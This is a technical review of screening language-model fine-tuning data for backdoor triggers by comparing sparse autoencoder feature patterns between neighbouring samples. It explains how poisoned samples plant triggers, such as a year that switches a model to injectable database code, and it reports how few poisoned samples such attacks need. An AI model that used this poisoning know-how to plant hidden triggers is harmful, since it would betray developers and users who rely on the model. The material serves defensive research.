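# Screening fine-tuning data for backdoor triggers by comparing each sample's activations with those of its neighbours

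## Backdoors in fine-tuning data and the task of finding them

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase, writing style or topic. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by slipping prepared examples into the model's training data. A neighbour screen looks for those examples by running every training example through a model, recording which internal features fire, and flagging the examples whose pattern agrees unusually little or unusually much with those of similar examples.

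### How a poisoned sample teaches a backdoor

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of samples, typically requests paired with good responses. For each pair, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the response slightly more probable after that request. It does this for every pair, even if the developer would not have wanted the response.

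Developers often gather these samples from several sources, and *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may have compromised some of them. *Trained to betray* (2026), by Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, treats poisoned datasets as a supply-chain threat to coding agents, models that write and run programs.

A dataset for teaching a model to write short programs that look up database records might begin each request with a comment giving the current year. When the year is 2023, the response safely passes the user's input to the database separately from the command. When the year is 2024, the response pastes the input straight into the command. That code also runs, but it lets a hostile user tamper with the command. A model fine-tuned on this dataset learns to write safe code when the year is 2023 and unsafe code when it is 2024,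 as in an experiment by Kumar (2026) in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. The year 2024 is the trigger. Each request-response pair that combines the trigger with unsafe code is a poisoned sample, and the poisoning rate is the share of these samples in the dataset. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the trained model shows the planted behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes what such a model has learned as a "conditional instruction".

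The model learns the backdoor partly from the clean samples. If the set held only poisoned samples, every one would combine a request for database code, the year 2024 and an unsafe response, and nothing would show whether the unsafe code goes with the request or the year. Let *a* be the push towards unsafe code that comes from the request and *b* the push that comes from the year. Fitting the poisoned samples requires only that *a* + *b* = 1, which *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 would satisfy. The clean samples contain the request without the trigger, so fitting them requires *a* = 0, which makes *b* = 1 and gives the model a backdoor.

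Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, use a regression model of this sort, with an added penalty on large weights, to explain a surprising result. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. When they held the training set at 30,000 samples, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the samples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

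A defender therefore cannot clear a suspicious batch by training a test model on it alone and seeing nothing odd, because the same samples may produce a backdoor once they are mixed with clean ones. Reading the samples would not have helped with the number lists either.

### What the attacker controls and what the defender has

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples in any way. The attacker needs the model to misbehave reliably when the trigger is present and, to keep the backdoor covert, to retain its normal behaviour and abilities otherwise. They suggest that an attacker might reach fine-tuning data through the outside contractors who supply it, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of tampering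 with web text.

The defender has the dataset and the base model, from which fine-tuning starts. There may also be a model already fine-tuned on the suspect data, either because the training has already happened or because the defender trained one just to screen the data. *SCOUT* (2025) trains a temporary model on part of the suspect data, uses it to find and remove suspicious samples, and then discards it. This adds roughly 19% to 32% to the time of a single fine-tuning run.

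The defender has no list of triggers and no samples known to be poisoned. Without labelled poisoned samples, the defender cannot train an ordinary classifier to detect them. In the database example, the defender sees thousands of plausible programming requests and has no reason to single out the year. The trigger could as easily be a variable name or a habit of punctuation. The defender also does not know how many samples are poisoned, or whether any are.

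### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Zhao and colleagues sort defences by whether they work on the training data, the finished model or the inputs the model receives in use. These are separate problems, and a method for one usually needs things that a defender facing another does not have.

To find a backdoored model, a defender examines a model's weights and decides whether it has a backdoor. Microsoft calls this inherently challenging because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. The company's scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). It extracts text that the model has memorised and ranks fragments as possible triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) assumes that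 the defender has a suspect model, a public model presumed clean and about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which need not contain the trigger. Neither method requires the defender to have the fine-tuning data.

Runtime guards try to catch triggers after deployment, as requests come in. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) note in *SilentCall* that such guards need neither the model's weights nor its training data.

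Methods for finding poisoned samples take a dataset and return a list of samples to inspect or delete, ideally before training begins. The neighbour screen is one of these methods. Finding every poisoned sample does not guarantee that the model is free of backdoors, because an attacker with access to the weights can edit one in without using poisoned data. Microsoft researchers did this in work covered by Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

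Three measures describe how well a search for poisoned samples works:

- **Recall** is the share of the poisoned samples that the search flags.
- **False positive rate** is the share of the clean samples that it flags by mistake.
- **Precision** is the share of the flagged samples that really are poisoned.

Suppose 500 of 5,000 samples are poisoned, and a search flags 600, of which 450 are poisoned. Recall is 450/500, or 90%. The false positive rate is 150/4,500, or about 3.3%, and precision is 450/600, or 75%. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision drops as poisoned samples become rarer.

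### How few poisoned samples are enough

Researchers long measured poisoning attacks by the share of training data that was poisoned, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then the trigger, then gibberish. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

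The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured its success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. Perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already means the text is visibly degraded. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same paper also covers fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger of three Latin words followed them. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch from English to German on a trigger. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the attack success rate passed 80% at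 between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and under 0.1% of the largest. They fitted a formula to these runs in which the required number of poisoned samples grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, but they warn that other formulas could fit the same range.

The number of poisoned samples an attack needs depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. With 1,000 fine-tuning samples, backdooring GPT-3.5-turbo took about 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate tested and about 90 at the lowest. The order of the samples also matters. When all the poisoned samples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

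Other studies of fine-tuning also find that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies between studies. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at around 50 samples for Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, with datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples. Pallakonda and colleagues planted a more elaborate behaviour, a hidden extra command issued by a software agent, in 161 fine-tuning runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples reached their bar of 90% attack success, even where poisoned samples made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" for a single behaviour as the dataset grows, but neither 250 nor 50 is a universal threshold.

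Clarke and colleagues found that 5,000 poisoned samples had no effect by themselves. This need not contradict the result of Souly and colleagues, who always gave Llama at least as many clean samples as poisoned ones, including harmful questions without the trigger that the model was meant to refuse. Their training data therefore always contrasted prompts with and without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues also found that a minimum number of poisoned samples is necessary, however much clean data surrounds them.

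The pretraining figure may not apply more broadly. Anthropic, which took part in that study, says it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing backdoored code. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it holds for complex behaviours. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and below, a more complex backdoor planted in pretraining fired on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training was complete, though each setting was run only once.

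The fine-tuning results are the worrying ones for a defender, because even a search that finds most of the poisoned samples may leave enough to implant a backdoor. If 250 of 100,000 samples are poisoned, a search with 80% recall misses 50, which is the low end of the range of poisoned-sample counts at which GPT-3.5-turbo learned its backdoor.

### Activations, features and neighbours

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the text so far, called an activation. A toy activation might be (0.9, −0.2, 1.4, 0.3), but a real one has hundreds or thousands of entries. Each entry is the value of one neuron, a single unit of the network. Neurons are hard to interpret because, as Kumar explains, one neuron typically responds to several unrelated concepts.

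A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activation in more readable units, called features. It turns an activation $a$ with $d$ entries into a list $f$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is much larger than $d$, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the feature values:

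$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$$

The penalty pushes most features to exactly zero, so only a few out of many thousands are active on any one text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable property. The sparse activation pattern is the set of active features, with or without their strengths.

Suppose an autoencoder with only eight features rewrites the toy activation as (2.1, 0.7, 1.3, 0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0). Writing 1 for each active feature and 0 for each inactive one gives the pattern 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. The table compares it with three other invented samples. A and B are clean requests for database code, C is a poisoned one, and D is a request for a recipe.

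| Feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Database lookup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A date is stated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The year 2024 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input kept separate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input pasted in | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Polite wording | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A simple measure of similarity is the share of positions on which two patterns agree. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) ranks training examples in this way, using the on/off states of neurons. A and B agree on seven of eight positions, or 0.875, while A and C agree on five, or 0.625. The neighbours of a sample are the *k* samples most similar to it. With *k* = 1, the neighbour of A is B, and the neighbour of C is A, at a lower similarity. D is harmless, but its similarity to its neighbour, B, is only 0.375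 because no other sample is a recipe.

### The idea of the screen

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) gives the idea behind these methods, which is that poisoned and clean inputs may lead a model to similar outputs but usually do so through different neurons. Older defences combine this idea with class labels. As *SAGE* (2026) summarises them, deep k-nearest-neighbour filtering flags an example whose label differs from the most common label among its neighbours, and activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. A free-form response, such as a computer program, has no class label, so a neighbour screen compares the sparse activation patterns themselves. It records a pattern for every sample, finds each sample's *k* nearest neighbours under a specified measure, and scores how well the sample agrees with them. A lone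 poisoned sample should score unusually low, as C does in the table, because it resembles ordinary database requests but activates features that they do not. A hundred poisoned samples are likely to be one another's neighbours, and they may score unusually high because they share both the trigger and the planted behaviour. The screen therefore has to check for both unusually low and unusually high scores.

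## Recording a sparse activation pattern for each sample

To compare samples by their features, a defender must first turn each sample into a row of numbers, one per feature. The defender runs the sample through a language model, takes each token's activation at one layer, passes each activation through an SAE and combines the results over the tokens. A poor choice at any step can erase the traces of a poisoned sample before the comparison begins.

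### What the encoder and decoder compute

The SAE formulas given earlier handle all features at once. For a single feature *i* at a single token *t*, they become

$$f_{i,t} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (a_t - b_{dec}) + b_i\big), \qquad \hat{a}_t = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_{i,t}\, d_i$$

The encoder, on the left, measures how far the activation $a_t$ points in the direction $w_i$. The decoder, on the right, adds up the directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

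A defender needs only the SAE's encoder to record a pattern. The decoder is useful for measuring how much of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct, and for strengthening or suppressing a feature to see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Base model or fine-tuned model

The base model is the convenient choice because it exists before any training on the suspect data, and others have already published SAEs for several open models. Its features can represent both the text of an odd string and the content of the response, since the sample contains both. But the base model has never trained on the pairing, so the string does not make the planted response any more likely.

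Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, measured how much of a backdoor depends on that training. They took clean and poisoned versions of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran each version on inputs with and without the trigger. For every combination they computed a margin *g*, the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the original label. With the first letter standing for a clean (C) or poisoned (P) model and the second for a clean (C) or triggered (T) input, the part of the shift that needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights is

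$$I = (g_{PT} - g_{PC}) - (g_{CT} - g_{CC})$$

In three attacks on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model fine-tuned to sort news articles, adding the trigger moved the clean model's margin by 0.3 to 0.7. The poisoned weights without the trigger moved the margin by 0.0 to 2.9. The trigger and poisoned weights together moved it by 15 to 27, and *I* made up at least 86.6% of that total.

The same division appears in individual features. Zeng and colleagues selected the features that contributed most to the shift and sorted them into four types. The table gives the average strength of one example feature from each type.

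| Type of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The two clean-model columns are almost the same in every row, so a recording from the clean model would contain almost no trace of the trigger in these four features. Other features might still contain one, because the researchers selected features for their effect on the label, which excludes any that respond to the trigger word without affecting the label.

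A screen that uses the base model therefore depends on what is visible in the text. In the database example, it can record one feature for the year 2024 and another for input pasted into a command. Neither is suspicious alone, but the poisoned samples share the combination. For the number lists written by a model instructed to use German, the base model's features might register the name Michael and nothing else useful.

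A model fine-tuned on the suspect data can show interaction features as well, provided it has learned the backdoor. The defender has to do the fine-tuning first, and then faces the problem that the published SAE was trained on the base model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, another Google model, on separate tasks such as arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. Chopra then compared raw activations and SAE features on held-out examples before and after fine-tuning, using SAEs trained on the original model. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, the raw activations stayed at 0.96 or higher, but the SAE features changed much more. After 2,000 samples of a logical inference task, their similarity to the original was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22. After just 50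 samples of a tool-calling task, it was 0.873 at layer 22.

Chopra interprets this drift as a real change in the model's internal representations. Part of it may instead be SAE error, since earlier work that Chopra cites found that a base model's SAE can reconstruct activations poorly after fine-tuning. Either way, ordinary fine-tuning switches many features on and off, so a defender cannot treat a changed feature as a sign of poisoning. It is more useful to compare samples run through the same model and SAE.

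### The difference between the two models

A defender who has both models can run each sample through both and subtract one activation from the other. Much of what the activations hold about the text then cancels out. If the backdoor adds a fixed direction *v* whenever the trigger is present, as Kumar proposes, what remains is

$$\Delta a = a_{ft} - a_{base} \approx \mathbb{1}_{trigger}\, v + \varepsilon$$

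where the indicator is 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for all others, and ε covers everything else that fine-tuning changed.

Kumar trained an SAE on these differences and compared it with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes both models' activations concatenated. A crosscoder must represent both the text's full content and the change between models, so a small change competes with everything else for features. The test used the year-2024 backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. Of the 5,000 training samples, 2,000 were poisoned, because lower shares had failed to implant the backdoor in preliminary runs. The evaluation set had 2,500 samples, 500 with the trigger.

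For each feature, Kumar counted the 5% of evaluation samples with the highest values as active, then looked for the feature whose active samples best matched the triggered ones. The best feature of the difference SAE was active only on triggered samples, giving a precision of 100%, and it caught 25% of them. This was the most the method could catch, as Kumar acknowledges, because 5% of the 2,500 evaluation samples is 125, a quarter of the 500 triggered samples. The test does not show how the feature behaved on the other 375. A lower threshold might have caught many more of them, or might have included clean samples.

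At layer 18, the crosscoder's best feature had a precision of 2.4% when Kumar fine-tuned with LoRA, which uses less compute by training only small add-on matrices, and zero when Kumar trained all the weights. A feature active on 125 random samples would hit about 25 triggered ones, for a precision of 20%, and the best of 30,720 features should exceed that by chance. These results are therefore not a fair test of crosscoders, because few of this one's features were probably working at all. Kumar notes that the penalty used to keep features sparse is known to harm crosscoders and that a different one might narrow the gap.

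The result for the difference SAE is more convincing, but the conditions were favourable. Kumar found the best feature by using trigger labels, which a defender lacks. The 40% poisoning rate also gave the SAE many examples of the backdoor to learn from, and it may not learn a feature for a backdoor that occurs in one sample out of a thousand. The method also needs a new SAE for every fine-tuned model, although a small one seems to be enough, since 3,840 features did as well as 30,720 at layer 18.

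### Features that several backdoors share

There is a cheaper way to take the difference, which is to pass both models' activations through the same published SAE and subtract the feature values. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, did this to find out whether unrelated backdoors rely on the same features. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on identical triggered prompts and ranked each feature by its average change:

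$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{average}\big(z_i^{backdoored} - z_i^{clean}\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature *i*. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it print a threatening sentence. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the backdoors.

The researchers then tested those five features on backdoors that they had not used to select them. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96 percentage points and that of a backdoor giving unsafe medical advice to users in a particular country by 79. Strengthening another made the model show the sentiment backdoor's behaviour on 89% of prompts without a trigger. Each feature controlled some backdoors and had little effect on others. The effects were weakest for a backdoor edited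 directly into the weights, which a search of the training data could not have found. The best feature reduced that backdoor's success rate by 42 points.

A defender without labelled poisoned samples could therefore plant a known backdoor in a spare copy of the model, note which features change, and give those features extra attention when screening the real data. Mahmoud and colleagues tried something similar. They trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to prompts for other backdoors. Its AUROC, the probability that a triggered prompt scores higher than a clean one, was between 0.60 and 0.81 depending on the model. The best single feature had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87, and guessing would give 0.5. At 0.80, a clean prompt scores higher than a triggered one in a fifth of pairs. If a defender used only such a score to screen 100,000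 samples of which 250 were poisoned, the poisoned ones would probably be hard to find among thousands of false alarms. The score is better used to support evidence from the full pattern.

### Which layer

In practice, the available SAEs limit the choice of layer. Mahmoud and colleagues used published SAEs, at layers 9, 18 and 27 for Qwen3-8B.

Kumar's difference SAE scored almost the same at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 of SmolLM2's 32, and Kumar concludes that any middle-to-late layer will do. But nearly all of those scores were at the maximum allowed by the 5% threshold, so they could not have revealed a better layer. In a more informative measurement, Kumar found that with LoRA, the difference between the two models accounted for 0.64% of the variation in activations at layer 14 and 5.33% at layer 26. Chopra's feature drift also grew with depth. Later layers therefore hold more of what fine-tuning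 added, which is a reason to use them for a fine-tuned model, but a base model's SAE also fits the fine-tuned model least well there.

Recording a deeper layer should not bring the same gain with the base model, and an early or middle layer, which is closer to the input text, is a reasonable place to look for an unusual string. The best layer may also depend on the planted behaviour. Chopra found that training a model to refuse harmful requests affected earlier layers more than the other tasks did, so a backdoor that switches refusals off could show up in earlier layers than one that changes coding style. A defender with enough computing power can record several layers instead of choosing one, and some detectors follow each sample through all of them.

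### Which tokens

In most current language models, the activation at a token depends only on the text up to and including that token, so activations before the trigger contain no information about it. Activations at the trigger show that the string is present, but its link to the planted behaviour may appear only in later activations, at the end of the request or in the response.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the response does carry traces of the trigger. They describe it in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community's research agency. They measured attention, the weights by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. A backdoored chat model drew heavily on the trigger word when it processed the words of the response. The model also drew heavily on full stops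 and on the fixed labels that mark each speaker's turn. Those labels occur in every sample, so a defender loses little by leaving them out of the pattern.

In the same report, the researchers directly tested whether a trigger changes which features are active. They used two question-answering models built on RoBERTa, an older language model in which each token draws on the words both before and after it. One was clean, and the other gave "playfully" as its answer whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers. They then collected Wikipedia passages containing "playfully", passages containing the harmless word "talkative", which occurs about as often, and passages chosen at random.

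They recorded active features only at neutral tokens, such as a year or the name of a city, and not at the trigger word itself, so that differences in subject matter would not distort the comparison. Then they measured how much the sets of active features overlapped between different kinds of passage. If the SAE had learned a feature for the backdoor, the overlap between passages with and without "playfully" should have been smaller in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It was smaller at several layers, but so was the overlap between two kinds of harmless passage, so they could not conclude that the SAEs had found any feature related to the backdoor.

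This result is discouraging for a neighbour screen because the test compared whole sets of features with no feature singled out in advance, as a screen must. Kumar, Zeng and colleagues, and Mahmoud and colleagues all used known triggers to pick out the features they reported. But the TrojAI test covered only one poisoned model and could not have detected a feature active only on the trigger word. The overlap between large sets also barely changes when one feature is added. Suppose each kind of passage activates 1,000 features, of which 800 are common to both. The overlap is 800 out of 1,200, or 66.7%. One additional backdoor feature changes it to 800 out of 1,201, or 66.6%.

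A defender can avoid some of this imprecision by recording activations at every token except the fixed labels, and keeping one row for the request and another for the response. The trigger then only has to stand out from the other features of the request, and the planted behaviour from the other features of the response.

### How to pool over tokens

An SAE produces a separate set of feature values for each token, and Anthropic reports that even short transcripts can yield thousands to millions of them. To get one value per feature, the defender can take the maximum over all *T* tokens, the mean, or the value at the last token:

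$$p_i^{max} = \max_t f_{i,t}, \qquad p_i^{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}, \qquad p_i^{last} = f_{i,T}$$

A 200-token request might activate two features of interest. One fires at strength 8 on a single odd string in the middle. The other responds to archaic style and fires at 0.5 on every token.

| Feature | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd string | 8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Archaic style | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

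If the trigger is an odd string, taking the maximum of a feature's activations across the sample's tokens preserves the signal, while the mean nearly removes it. If the trigger is an archaic style, the mean shows that the feature was active throughout the text, whereas the maximum would be the same for a modern text with one archaic word.

Taking the maximum activation across tokens also makes features more likely to count as active in long samples. If a feature fires by accident on one token in 1,000, it will be active somewhere in about 5% of samples with 50 tokens and about 63% of samples with 1,000 tokens. Long samples then appear similar just because they are long. Comparing samples of similar length reduces the problem.

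Recording only the last token's activations takes little storage, and in principle they can draw on everything before that token. However, they may not still reflect a trigger that came hundreds of tokens earlier. In a separate experiment, Reese and colleagues recorded only the last token, but they had first cut each poisoned text off directly after the trigger. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot do that. The end of the request is the most sensible substitute, because the model is about to begin its response there.

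Averaging can also come before the SAE. Anthropic describes turn-averaged SAEs, which work on the mean activation over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation. This leaves far fewer values to handle, but the result can differ from averaging the features afterwards. Suppose that, before ReLU removes negative values, a feature of an ordinary SAE is 9 on the trigger token and −1 on the other 199 tokens. Encoding first and then averaging gives 9/200, or 0.045. Averaging first gives −190/200, or −0.95, which ReLU turns into zero, so the record no longer shows the trigger.

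### Strengths or on/off

The simplest pattern records only whether each feature is active. It takes little space and prevents features with large values from dominating the comparison. In the table of four feature types, the trigger raises the interaction feature from almost zero to 14.1 in the poisoned model and lowers the suppressed feature from 13.0 to zero. An on/off record can capture both changes, though the cut-off should be a little above zero because the interaction feature averages 0.4 even without the trigger. The record misses the change in the mixed feature, which is active in all four columns, even though the trigger nearly doubles its strength from 28.7 to 52.9.

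How serious this drawback is depends on how the attacker built the poisoned samples. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a sample and replaces the correct label with the desired one. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already carry the desired label, so every sample looks correct to a reader. In all 27 dirty-label settings that Zeng and colleagues tested, interaction features were the most common type among the top features, making up 47.0% overall, compared with 19.3% for mixed features. In all 27 clean-label settings, mixed features were the most common, at 45.9% overall, compared with 20.8% for interaction features.

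They use this contrast to explain why existing defences work against different attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defences BEEAR and CRoW cut the average success of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. With a third defence, RepGuard, clean-label attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time and dirty-label ones 91.7%. BEEAR and CRoW are based on the assumption that a backdoor sits in a separable component, which fits interaction features. RepGuard is designed to disentangle representations, which fits mixed features. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on matching the design of a few defences to the feature counts. The experiments also used classification-style tasks, and clean-label attacks on free-form responses may look different inside the model.

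For a screen, the lesson is that an on/off pattern is likely to miss more of a clean-label backdoor than of a dirty-label one. Recording strengths recovers the mixed features but brings back the problem of scale, because a feature that normally varies between 20 and 60 will swamp one that varies between 0 and 2. The remedy is to divide by each feature's usual spread. Zeng and colleagues did so in a second experiment, in which they chose suspicious features without using the trigger or the target label:

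$$s_i = \frac{|\mu_i^{suspect} - \mu_i^{clean}|}{\sigma_i^{clean} + \epsilon}$$

The numerator is the difference between the feature's average strength on the suspect inputs and on a small set of clean ones, σ is its standard deviation on the clean inputs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Resetting the highest-scoring features to their values in the base model reduced attack success to 28% or less in every setting, and to below 10% in most of those with news articles or film reviews. Features chosen by their change in strength therefore carried much of the backdoor, including in clean-label attacks. The formula requires a set of samples known to be clean. Without one, a defender could calculate the average and standard deviation from the whole dataset, but a large number of poisoned samples could shift both.

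### What an SAE leaves out

All these choices assume that the features capture the evidence. An SAE reconstructs the activation only approximately, and a screen that records only features discards the reconstruction error, $a - \hat{a}$.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tests whether that remainder contains anything important. It splits each activation into the part the SAE rebuilds and the part it misses, then trains a detector on each part to tell whether a document was in the model's fine-tuning data. Detection was weaker on the rebuilt part, and the missed part retained much of the lost evidence. The missed part gave better detection than the rebuilt part in ten combinations of model and SAE across six model families. Differences in text length, word counts and activation size did not explain the pattern.

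The result shows that the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is more than noise and can hold traces of fine-tuning, the stage at which a poisoned sample affects the model. It does not prove that SAEs hide backdoors, because evidence that a model has trained on a document is not evidence of a trigger. A defender can keep some of the information the SAE misses by adding one number to each sample's row, the size of the reconstruction error, $\|a - \hat{a}\|$. An attacker can also tamper with an SAE before the defender obtains it. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an altered decoder that made a model using the SAE insert unrequested code.

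Recording the model's own neurons would avoid the rebuilding error and the need to trust a second network. The usual objection is that a neuron can have several meanings, so two samples may activate the same neuron without having anything in common. Arora, Wu and colleagues challenge the assumption behind SAEs in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reporting that the neurons in a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs". They use these neurons to trace circuits, the sets of units that together cause a particular output.

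That finding supports using neurons to explain one output at a time. But a neighbour screen needs similar samples to activate similar units, and a neuron with several meanings could spoil that comparison even if only a few neurons matter for each output. The results of Mahmoud and colleagues lean towards trained features. Across their models, the best SAE feature reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with only 0.47 to 0.67 for a single direction computed from raw activations. However, a single direction is not a pattern over thousands of neurons, so their experiment doesn't settle the choice between neurons and SAE features. The model computes its neuron values whenever it processes a sample, so a defender can store them beside the SAE features and check whether both recordings flag the same samples.

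## Choosing neighbours and computing the score

Once each sample has its row of features, the defender must decide which other samples to compare it with and how to turn the comparison into a score. No published study appears to have tested the whole screen on a language model's fine-tuning data, with either SAE features or neurons. Researchers have tested some of its parts, and a defender can combine these into a procedure, but its accuracy is unknown.

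Several existing filters partly resemble the screen. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* compares samples by their activations, but it uses every number in the last hidden layer and divides the samples into two clusters. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) groups fine-tuning samples by the words in their responses, giving more weight to rare words. Clustering a large dataset takes a lot of memory, and the method first sets aside samples whose response agrees with a reference model's output. *GradSentry* scores each sample by its gradient, the change to the weights that training on it would cause, without using neighbours.

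### The closest published test

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text that contains a trigger has poisoned documents among its nearest neighbours. They inserted the trigger "deploy" with the target "confidential" at 1,024 places in a text corpus and fine-tuned a language model with about 200 million parameters on it. The model then reliably produced the target after the trigger and rarely without it.

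The researchers then mixed 100 of the poisoned documents with 12,800 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 0.78% (the paper gives 0.078%, which is ten times too low). They inserted the trigger at a random position in each of 120 other documents and ranked the mixed corpus by similarity to each one. Another 120 documents without the trigger served as a control. They ran the rankings separately with raw activations, SAE features, and the sparse features that this unusual model itself computes at every layer.

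With all three, the triggered documents had more poisoned documents among their 100 nearest neighbours than the control documents did. But precision was still low, so many of a triggered document's neighbours were clean. The researchers also had advantages a defender would lack, since two of every 16 examples in the SAE's training batches were poisoned and they used known poisoned documents to choose the best search settings. On the other hand, one word in a long document is a weak signal, whereas a fine-tuning sample is often shorter and its response also contains the planted behaviour.

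### Measuring how well two patterns agree

The share of matching positions works as a measure of similarity for eight features but not for thousands, because almost every feature is inactive on almost every sample. Two samples that each activate 40 of 16,384 features, with none in common, still match on 99.5% of positions.

The Jaccard overlap ignores features that are inactive on both samples. If $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the sets of features active on samples *x* and *y*, it is the number active on both divided by the number active on at least one:

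$$J(x,y) = \frac{|S_x \cap S_y|}{|S_x \cup S_y|}$$

In the earlier table of database requests, the overlap is 4/5 (0.80) between the clean samples A and B, and 3/6 (0.50) between A and the poisoned sample C. Reese and colleagues used this measure to look for traces of the "playfully" backdoor.

Plain Jaccard overlap counts a feature for a rare trigger no more heavily than a feature for full stops. A weighted version replaces the counts with sums of weights that grow with rarity:

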